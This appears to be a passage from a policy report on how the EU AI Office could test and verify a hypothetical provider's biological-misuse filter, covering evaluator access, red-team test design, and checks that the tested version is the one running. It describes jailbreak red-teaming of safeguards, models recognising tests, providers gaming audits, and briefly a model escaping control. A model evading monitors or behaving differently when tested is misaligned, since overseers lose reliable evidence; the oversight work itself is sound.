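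The Act may exempt testing before release, which could limit the Commission's access to a model as well as the questions it can ask. A New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, accepts this reading. If it is right, the Commission may be unable to compel access until the public has the model.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details. The access may include:

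- APIs and the provider's internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction

The Commission's access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", so officials can compare what they are given with what the provider's own staff have. If Tarn's red team can switch off the filter and read its scores, Tarn can hardly argue that the Commission's testers can't. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds, because a provider could otherwise offer an interface so slow that a test of 60,000 requests would take months.

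The access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. To test Tarn's filter, the Commission could easily justify asking for the service with the filter on and off. Asking for the weights would be harder to justify, because the filter is a separate program.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of its access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise Tarn could read the test questions and tune its filter to them. But Tarn's account monitoring depends on logs, so a test without them leaves out one of the safeguards and makes the service look weaker than it is. Turning off logging can also turn off blocking by accident, as in Anthropic's eleven-month gap, when a single setting disabled both. Testers should therefore regularly send a few requests that the filter is known to block, to confirm that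 it is still on, and test account monitoring separately with logging enabled.

The AI Office is still working out how to use the broadest forms of access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invited proposals for a January workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with employee-like access. The open questions include what evaluators should see, how long they should stay, and how to resolve disputes about widening the scope.

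### What each level of access can reveal

In 2024, most outside testers could only send a model questions and read its answers, which is known as black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this can produce misleading results and prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. Separating the components is essential for Tarn because a refusal could come from either the model or the filter.

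| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves open | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether an attack gets a harmful answer out of the whole service | Which safeguard stopped a failed attack | The provider may recognise the testers and study their questions |
| Visible reasoning | Signs that the model recognised a test; how a monitoring model judged a request | Reasoning that the model does not write down | Competitors could train their own models on leaked reasoning |
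| Helpful-only version | What the model can do for an attacker once refusals are gone; how the filter performs without them | What retraining could add | Anyone who steals a tester's login gets a model that doesn't refuse |
| Internal activity | Knowledge or test awareness that doesn't show in the answers | What an ambiguous signal means | Design secrets could leak |
| Weights | How the model behaves after retraining; whether unlearned knowledge comes back | How well filters and account checks work | Any extra copy gives thieves another target |

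To test the filter, an official would benefit most from having the helpful-only version of the model, the filter's scores, and a way to turn each safeguard on or off. More access is not always more useful, since an official with Tarn's weights could retrain the model for months without learning anything about the filter.

When a test requires the weights, officials may not need a copy. Casper, Ezell and colleagues described an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it. The Commission could do this on Tarn's own machines, since the regulation covers hosting infrastructure. If it took a copy instead, it would have to protect that copy against the same attackers as Tarn does.

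Visible reasoning is the easiest of these sources to read, but it may become less informative. UK AISI has warned that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Uuk writes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Interpretability research, which studies what a model computes between the question and the answer, could partly fill this gap. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to build monitors for its live services, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

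An official can use interpretability to decide what to test next, but should not pass or fail a model based on it. If a tool suggested that Tarn's model had recognised 40% of the test conversations as artificial, the testers could write more realistic ones and see whether the results changed. The regulation also appears to allow them to suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness and repeat the questions, because it covers changes to the system's state. They would probably depend on the provider's tools and staff for this at first.

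### How the British and American institutes test

UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have been doing this kind of work for longer than the AI Office, by agreement with the companies. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an early joint exercise in which the two institutes had a limited period to test the abilities of OpenAI's o1 in cybersecurity, biology and software development. They shared their findings with OpenAI before the model's public release.

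Their later work on safeguards was much more thorough. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, before either was released. The institute received helpful-only versions, prototypes of safeguards, internal policies and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some mitigations so that the testers could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week. Whenever UK AISI found weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI tested them again.

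UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and several led to changes. OpenAI trained some classifiers further and corrected product settings that had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. Towards the end of the testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the test, but an ordinary user who tried the same would probably have been banned.

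Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with its classifiers' live scores. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, so that they addressed a class of weaknesses instead of only the one the testers had found.

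CAISI also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but after further analysis it combined them with another type of attack, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have wrongly reported that the flaws were harmless.

The companies wrote these accounts and had reasons to present the collaboration favourably. Still, they admit to specific faults, and the changes they describe are plausible results of the testing. The institutes' weakness is that they depend on the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but point out that the institute can't compel companies to share models and that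 its access has been under threat. The institute isn't asking for powers over developers either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states that it does not seek to "mandate requirements" for them.

The Commission can compel access, but it can't fully copy this way of working. Engineers may be less open with testers whose findings could lead to a fine. The purpose is also different. Repairing a safeguard every week is a good way to improve it, but a regulator checking whether a particular version meets a requirement has to test that version unchanged.

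### Designing a test of Tarn's filter

A compliance test starts with a claim that the result could contradict. "The filter is robust" is too vague. The Commission and Tarn might instead agree to test the claim that people with a biology degree, given four hours per task, can get the protected model to solve fewer than 10% of tasks on a forbidden subject. They would also agree that the test supports this claim only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 10%. They would set the limit before the test so that Tarn couldn't argue for 15%, or a critic for 5%, after seeing the results.

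The test tasks are difficult to choose. Testers shouldn't try to get real help with weapons, since each success would produce dangerous material. But harmless tasks wouldn't test Tarn's safeguards, which are supposed to let them through. One solution is for Tarn to prepare a test version of its safeguards that treats a harmless subject as forbidden, such as a complicated laboratory procedure with baker's yeast. The Commission picks the subject, and Tarn uses the same training method, amount of data and threshold as for the real safeguards. The result applies to the real safeguards only as far as the test version resembles them. Specialists with security clearance could check the resemblance by sending a small number of real dangerous requests in a secure setting.

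The rest of the plan might look like this:

1. **Versions.** Ten testers work with a helpful-only model that has no filter, and ten others with the fully protected version. Both groups get the same 200 tasks, 20 per tester. Nobody does the same task twice, because they would remember the answer.
2. **Time.** A task ends when the tester solves it or after four hours. The two groups together need at most 1,600 hours.
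3. **Stopping rule.** The test ends after all 200 tasks in each group, whatever the results so far. If the true success rate were 6%, there would be about a 16% chance of no successes in the first 30 tasks, and Tarn would be happy to stop there.
4. **Scoring.** Graders who don't know which version produced an answer decide whether it solves the task. Tarn doesn't suspend any accounts, but the testers record every blocked request.
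5. **Free search.** After the fixed test, the best testers get another 200 hours to look for a method that works on most tasks. The Commission reports this result separately. This phase could catch the kind of attack that CAISI found only on a second look.

Tarn can't change the model or the filter until the testers have finished. The testers who use the model without safeguards show whether the tasks are possible. If they solved only 15 of the 200, even a very low score with safeguards would be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

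### Reading the result

Suppose the testers solve 160 tasks without safeguards and 12 with them.

| Version | Tasks solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| With safeguards | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |

The safeguards clearly work against these testers, who solved about 13 times as many tasks without them, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance. But Tarn has narrowly failed to support its claim, because the interval reaches 10.2%. With 11 successes, the interval would have ended at 9.6%, so Tarn has a strong incentive to dispute the grading of a single answer. The graders should therefore not know which version they are scoring.

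The test was too small to rule out a true rate of 10% or more, but it doesn't prove that the rate is that high. If a test with 400 tasks found the same 6%, the interval would run from about 4.1% to 8.8%, and the claim would pass. The Commission should plan a test of that size from the start, or set rules in advance for adding tasks. If Tarn could keep adding tasks until the interval fell below 10%, a lucky run would eventually help it pass.

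The interval also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose one tester found a method that worked and had all 12 successes, while the other nine had none. The more relevant figure is then the share of testers who got past the safeguards, which is one in ten, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 40%. An official should therefore ask for results by tester as well as by task.

The records of blocked requests could improve Tarn's result. Suppose testers used a new account for each task, and in nine of the 12 successes they had been blocked three times before succeeding. Tarn's rule of suspending an account after three blocks would have stopped those nine, leaving three successes in 200, or 1.5%. This lower rate holds only if the attacker can't open another account.

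Separating the filter's effect from that of refusal training would require another group of testers who use the ordinary model with the filter off. Some of the 12 successes may not be due to the model, if testers already knew the answer. A group with a search engine but no access to the model would show how often testers succeed without the model.

The 6% can't replace the 5% in Tarn's risk calculation. The 5% is the share of groups that get past the safeguards over a whole project, while the 6% is the share of single tasks that individuals solved in four hours. A group may need to complete many tasks, which makes success less likely, but it may also have months to work on them or copy a published method. The test also doesn't measure the other factors in the calculation, so it can't establish that the residual risk is acceptable.

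### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Counts of the staff in the AI Office's safety unit range from 36, the figure Stan gave, to just over 40. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who put the number at 38, out of 145 people in the whole office, with another 34 in the regulation and compliance team. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which should help more with security reviews than with testing a model on biology.

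The test of Tarn's filter takes up to 1,600 hours, about one person's working year, not counting the time needed to write the tasks and grade the answers. If the AI Office ran a test of that size on ten providers for each of the four specified risks, it would need about 40 people for a year, which is the entire safety unit. Many of the models would have changed by the time the tests were finished.

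More staff may be on the way. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) anticipates about 40 contract posts during 2027 for enforcing the Act, if the budget allows. The skills it seeks include model evaluation, red-teaming, interpretability and the security of model weights. But some of the posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the first contract lasts only one year, which may put off experts whom AI companies would also like to hire. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

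Contractors already do part of the work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender with six lots, five of which each cover one type of systemic risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the Commission chose a group led by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that estimates the cost of breaking models' safeguards. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three years of tasks, including risk scenarios, evaluation tools, red-teaming and regular briefings. FAR.AI's partners include SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. A test like Tarn's requires these skills. But if the lots were equal and all ran for three years, each would have only about €500,000 a year.

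The AI Office can also draw on scientific advice. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate had become the office's lead scientific adviser and that the 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting. Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford and studies how to verify systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His expertise could improve the design of tests, but the office would still need people to carry them out.

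With its present staff, the AI Office can probably run a few thorough evaluations a year. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, quoted by Soares, wants it to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. That seems right, and the office could narrow the work further by testing only the claims that matter most to a provider's case. The office may not have started evaluating models yet. In November, an open letter summarised by Uuk was still urging the EU to follow up its information requests with evaluations where necessary, and to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their own tests.

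## Confirming that the mitigation tested is the one running

A test result for Tarn's filter applies to the version the testers attacked. Tarn can change the model and the filter the next day, so an official also has to find out whether users get the tested version.

### How a service drifts away from its test

Tarn might rewrite its system prompt, retrain the model to fix a fault, or loosen the filter's threshold after biologists complain. It may also run several versions of the model at once. If it sells three versions through an app, an API and two cloud companies, each with a strict and a loose filter setting, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations, and testing one gives little evidence about the other 23.

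A provider that says it tested "the model" could mean any of several versions. Under the Code's glossary (Future of Life Institute edition), one model can have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or mitigations. For risk assessment, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards. If Tarn writes that it "tested the model", an official should ask which of the 24 combinations it means.

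Some changes are unintended by the provider. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several from 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt on three occasions because of rogue employees or bad updates. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Test reports written before these incidents would not have revealed them.

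### Version registers and change logs

The easiest check is to compare records of what was tested and what is running. Both records need an exact identifier, and a product name is too vague. A better identifier is a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. Tarn can hash the weights, the filter, its threshold, the system prompt and the settings that decide which requests reach the filter, then combine these hashes into one identifier. The threshold matters as much as the rest because loosening it in effect creates a different safeguard.

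The Code requires some of these records. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe each version on the market or in use, and Measure 7.6 requires every updated report to have a changelog, a version number and a date. Providers must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. But the Code doesn't require hashes. Reports on the most capable models must usually be updated every six months. Otherwise, a provider has to update its report only when something materially undermines its case. Twenty small changes to a threshold could each look immaterial but together let many more requests through.

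Officials should therefore ask for the log that Tarn's engineers use to install and undo updates. If the testers finished on 3 March and the log contains a new threshold on 20 March, the test result doesn't apply after 20 March.

Registers record what a company meant to run, so one could have listed the right filter throughout Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

### Unannounced checks through ordinary accounts

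Officials can open test accounts to see what users get. Suppose Tarn's filter is missing for 5% of accounts. The chance that *n* randomly chosen accounts all have it is 0.95^*n*, which is just under 5% for 59 accounts. So 59 test accounts have a 95% chance of including at least one without the filter. If the filter were missing for only 1% of accounts, officials would need 299 test accounts for the same chance.

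Officials need to be able to tell from each account whether the filter is on. A refusal could also come from the model itself, so they need harmless questions that the filter blocks by mistake but the model alone would answer. They can collect these during a formal evaluation, when they can switch the filter on and off.

Choosing accounts at random is hard because the accounts that officials open are new and probably on cheap plans. If the filter is missing only for large companies with special contracts, all 59 checks will show it working. Officials could test 59 accounts from each access route and ask some existing customers to send questions for them. They also need to repeat the checks often, since a weekly check has only a one-in-seven chance of falling on the day of a one-day failure.

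The calculation also assumes that Tarn can't recognise the accounts. It could easily spot 59 accounts opened on the same afternoon with the same payment card. If it recognised 29 of them and made sure the filter was on for those, the other 30 would have about a 79% chance of finding the gap. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trick, in which a dishonest provider sends known test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Officials should vary the wording, timing and payment methods, and keep the questions secret.

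### Comparing the model's outputs

Even with the filter in place, the model behind it may have changed. Outsiders can check for this with statistical tests, because patterns in a model's answers shift when its weights or instructions change.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent 25 prompts to both a trusted copy of a model and a commercial service, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They counted how often two answers had the same character in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the service is probably running something other than the trusted model. In simulations, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time.

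Later methods need far less text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. These can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return such probabilities.

The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. With randomness set to its minimum, the unchanged model still alternates between the two, while a slightly altered model usually settles on one.

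In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) rely on the tendency of models to pick some options more often than others. They ask a model five questions, 50 times each, and compare the results with a stored profile. Each question has the model pick from a fixed set of options, such as numbers or colours.

| Method | Reported cost | What it found |
|---|---|---|
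| Whole answers (Gao and colleagues) | Under $1 per audit | 11 of 31 services differed from the Llama weights that Meta had published |
| Next-token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | 37 suspected changes at 189 services in just over four months |
| Tied tokens (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Changes at 8 of 53 services in 23 days |
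| Favourite choices (Miao and colleagues) | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models in a controlled test |

Most of the changes found in live services were at companies that host other developers' models. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. One of the eight later changes matches a public changelog entry, according to which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. So there is good evidence that hosts change models without telling users directly, but much less evidence that the original developers do.

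All these methods need a trusted sample for comparison. For a closed model like Tarn's, the AI Office could collect one at the end of a formal evaluation. Miao and colleagues' profiles take 5,000 answers and cost less than a dollar for the models they priced. Officials could then compare the profile every week with answers from ordinary accounts.

A regulator couldn't tell from an alarm what had changed. When Miao and colleagues added instructions about style or format, their test flagged one DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time, although the model was the same. A regulator would want to know about a new system prompt but has less reason to care about new server software. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Daily tests of Tarn's 24 combinations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce about 36 a month. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026)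 describes a way to reduce false alarms by accumulating evidence over time.

A pass is also weak evidence if the provider may be trying to cheat. Cai and colleagues found that Gao's test did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model. Miao and colleagues have estimated the share of substituted answers, but only in simulations. With 250 requests and half the answers substituted, their typical error was about six percentage points. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao's test to unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as certification, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

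Tarn could switch off its filter against biological weapons and still pass every one of these tests, because questions about colours never trigger it. Officials might adapt the idea of tied tokens by keeping a secret set of harmless questions that score just above the filter's threshold. If Tarn raised the threshold even slightly, some of these questions would start getting through. This would need a trial on a real filter first.

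### Logs that reveal tampering

A log can cover all traffic, while outside checks cover only a tiny share. For each conversation, Tarn could record the time, access route, version identifier, filter score, outcome and a hash of the text. At 200 bytes per entry, the entries for 10 million conversations a day would take up only 2 gigabytes daily.

To keep Tarn from rewriting the log later, each entry can include the hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If Tarn sends the latest hash to the AI Office once an hour, it can't alter earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the hash the Office holds. Officials can pick entries at random and ask for the conversations behind them, whose hashes must match those in the log.

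This protects entries only after Tarn has written them. It does not correct scores that were false when logged, or record traffic that bypassed the log. To detect missing traffic, officials still have to compare the number of entries with billing or network records for each route.

### Attestation step by step

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about the software it is running. The chip runs that software in a protected area with encrypted memory, which even the owner of the machine can't read or alter, and signs with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this hardware to link a test result to a running service. For Tarn, the procedure would be:

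1. The AI Office and its testers agree on the test code and questions.
2. The protected area starts from published software. The chip signs a hash of that software, and both sides check it before sending anything.
3. Tarn uploads its model in encrypted form, and the testers do the same with the test. Neither side sees the other's material.
4. The protected software hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and releases only the overall result.
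5. The chip signs a statement linking those hashes to the result, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When Tarn puts the model into service, protected software hashes it again and refuses to run it if the hash doesn't match the log.

Each user can also receive a signed statement that the answer they got came from the tested model. To cover Tarn's filter, the hashes would also have to include the filter, its threshold and the software that routes requests to it. Otherwise Tarn could attest to a filter that receives no traffic.

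The cost depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Most of the difference arose because ordinary processors are slow at this work. They expect an overhead of as little as five times on graphics chips with built-in protection. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight model on one such chip and measured a much smaller overhead. Protection reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

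An overhead of 3% would be easy to justify for a model that could help someone build a weapon. But the largest models need many chips working together, and Schnabl and colleagues listed this in 2025 as a limitation of protected hardware. A provider might test a smaller, compressed version instead. The protocol can prove that this version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51% on a general knowledge test, while the original scored 59%.

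Attestation also means trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of Tarn. Researchers have found attacks on several kinds of protected hardware. Running the test on chips from different manufacturers makes a forged result less likely, but each additional type of chip adds another place where the weights or test questions could leak. Tarn also has to cooperate, which Cai and colleagues consider the main obstacle. Some providers may already have part of the equipment because they use it to protect their weights.

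### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. Tarn would publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, Tarn could then produce a proof that this exact model had computed it, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

These proofs take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. Today's largest commercial models are far bigger, and these figures don't show how long a proof for one of them would take now.

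If a proof took five minutes per conversation, Tarn would need about 35,000 machines running around the clock to cover its 10 million daily conversations. One machine could prove 100 conversations that officials picked at random in a little over eight hours. Occasional proofs are therefore more realistic than continuous ones, at least for smaller models. Tarn would, however, have to commit to its model and log its answers before learning which conversations the officials would pick.

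### What a matching hash leaves open

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs establish which program ran, but not whether it works well. If Tarn's filter misses all questions in a particular language, even a perfect attestation confirms only that the same faulty filter is running everywhere.

They also cover only registered machines. Tarn, a thief, or anyone who downloaded published weights could run another copy on unregistered hardware. Officials can look for Tarn's own extra copies by comparing its computing capacity with its records. If Tarn has 50,000 chips and its registered services and training runs account for 30,000, officials should ask what the other 20,000 are used for.

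### Models that never leave the company

A provider can use a new model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Employees may also have versions for research with weaker filters or none. Outside accounts can't reach these internal models, so unannounced checks and output comparisons don't work on them.

The Code covers internal use. Measure 4.2 allows a provider to use a model only if the provider has found the risks acceptable. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe versions in use, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But the report is not due until the provider places the model on the market, so a model that Tarn uses only internally might never have one.

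The AI Office may still know that such a model exists, because the provider must notify the Commission when training passes the computation threshold. A signatory must also confirm its Framework within four weeks of that notification. Neither step shows which safeguards are running on the internal copies. The registers and protected logs described above could include those copies, and employee-level access would let officials check them, if the Act applies to models before release. Lawyers disagree about whether it does. Until that is settled, the AI Office depends largely on the provider's own account and on staff who report problems. This is a serious gap because a model can be stolen or escape its operators' control before release.

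### Privacy and trade secrets

A permanent feed of Tarn's conversations would be the surest way to know what is running, but it would give a public authority access to millions of people's medical worries, business plans and private messages, most of which have no bearing on whether the filter is on. Even a log without text can be sensitive, because a series of high filter scores on a named account suggests what its owner has been asking about. The log should use codes instead of names, and Tarn should keep the key that links them.

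Trade secrets are easier to protect. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, although a series of hashes reveals how often Tarn updates its model. The European Commission's implementing regulation restricts the disclosure of business secrets in documents that the Commission obtains in formal proceedings. If the Commission used Tarn's records in a case against a competitor, the competitor's staff would see them only with the secrets removed. Unredacted copies could go to named outside lawyers and experts, and in exceptional cases the Commission could withhold them even from those people. But these rules don't stop hackers, and a permanent connection to every provider would make the Commission an attractive target.

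The best compromise is probably to collect hashes, filter scores and independent traffic counts continuously, and to read conversations only in small random samples or when the numbers don't match. This would probably have exposed a gap like Anthropic's within days, without anyone reading the contractors' chats.

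## Using outside auditors and evaluators

The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, so it needs outside help with much of this work. A firm that already tests safeguards against biological misuse could start on Tarn's filter within weeks, while the AI Office might first have to recruit people with those skills.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that most governments struggle to hire and retain such specialists and to keep up with new models. They want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision, partly so that no single institution controls AI oversight. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so their field would benefit from the proposal. Still, the AI Office's staffing supports their argument.

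### Three different jobs

| Job | Question about Tarn | Who could do it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model | How often do skilled testers get past the filter? | Specialist evaluators | Whether the filter runs on every route to the model |
| Reviewing compliance | Has Tarn done what its Framework promises? | An accounting firm together with an AI evaluator | Whether the Framework promises enough |
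| Auditing the organisation | Does anything in Tarn's models, computers or decision-making create a risk it has overlooked? | A lead auditor with several specialist teams | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and deliberate deception |

Model evaluation is the only task for which the Code requires outside evaluators, with some exemptions. Under Measure 1.3, a provider must check at least once a year whether it has followed its Framework, but it can do the check itself.

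*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough for the risks. If Tarn had promised to test its filter once a year, it could pass a compliance review eleven months after its last test.

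Homewood and colleagues compare six types of firm that could do compliance reviews. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience doing such reviews and handling confidential information, but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared in May 2025. A joint team would combine these strengths, but it could become unclear who is accountable for the result.

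In the least demanding review, an accounting firm looks at policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. This announcement would be almost worthless to the AI Office, because a company could make it even after failing the review. In the most demanding review, the reviewer also examines technical records and checks a detailed list of controls. The company repeats the review every year, publishes a summary, and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

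Brundage and colleagues prefer audits of the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might approve Tarn's public app without knowing about a research version with weaker filters.

### What the Code requires of external evaluations

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the provider's own team, to test the model. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. The provider must give them adequate access, information, computing power and time. It must not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers without their express permission.

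The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The test of Tarn's filter described earlier would fit in that time. Twenty testers working up to 80 hours each would need ten days, which leaves ten for preparing the tasks, grading the answers and fixing faults. But an evaluator with only five testers would need 40 days for the testing alone.

Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 also requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants.

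The provider may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or publications. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A general method of defeating Tarn's filter might justify a longer delay. An official should ask how often Tarn has used this exception and whether it has since fixed the flaws whose publication it delayed.

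### How a provider could overuse the exemptions

A provider doesn't need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies only if the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference between the two models would materially increase the risk. The provider may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk.

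This exemption spares providers from paying for the same evaluation again after a trivial update, but small changes can add up. Suppose outsiders test a Tarn model that scores 60 on a biology benchmark, and each of the next five releases scores one point higher than the last. Tarn could call every step minor, although the fifth release scores 65 and outsiders have tested no model that scores above 60. Appendix 2 appears to allow this, because each new model can become a reference once Tarn has completed its own full assessment of it and the AI Office has its Model Report. An official should therefore compare every exempt model with the last one that outsiders tested.

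Some reference models may never have had an external evaluation. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference model if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

A provider is also exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. Tarn could make such a search fail by offering a low fee, demanding an immediate start, or insisting on a veto over publication. The AI Office should ask for the terms Tarn offered, the list of applicants and the reason for each rejection. It could also ask a few well-known evaluators whether they saw the call and why they didn't apply.

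Even if a provider genuinely tried and failed to get an external evaluation, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If Tarn's safety margin is the same as it would have been with an external evaluation, Tarn probably hasn't accounted for that uncertainty.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Under the Code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. An evaluator can accept a fee without becoming dependent, but one that earns half its income from Tarn could hardly afford to lose Tarn as a client. The Code doesn't limit the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one provider. According to Brundage and colleagues, other fields typically set this limit at 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees, which may be too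 strict for AI because there are so few companies to audit.

Stricter rules apply to experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 3 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as the expert's contracts with the provider "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The provider can object if it gives reasons, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

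If the Commission disqualified every evaluator with a recent contract, it would lose many of the most experienced ones. METR, for example, tested new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before their release in 2026. The regulation only requires the Commission to take such contracts into account, so it can still appoint these evaluators. A sensible compromise would be to let them design tests and have people without such ties grade the results.

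Auditors can report falsely when companies choose and pay them, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The auditors needed a licence, renewed every two years, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors had presumably made up their numbers.

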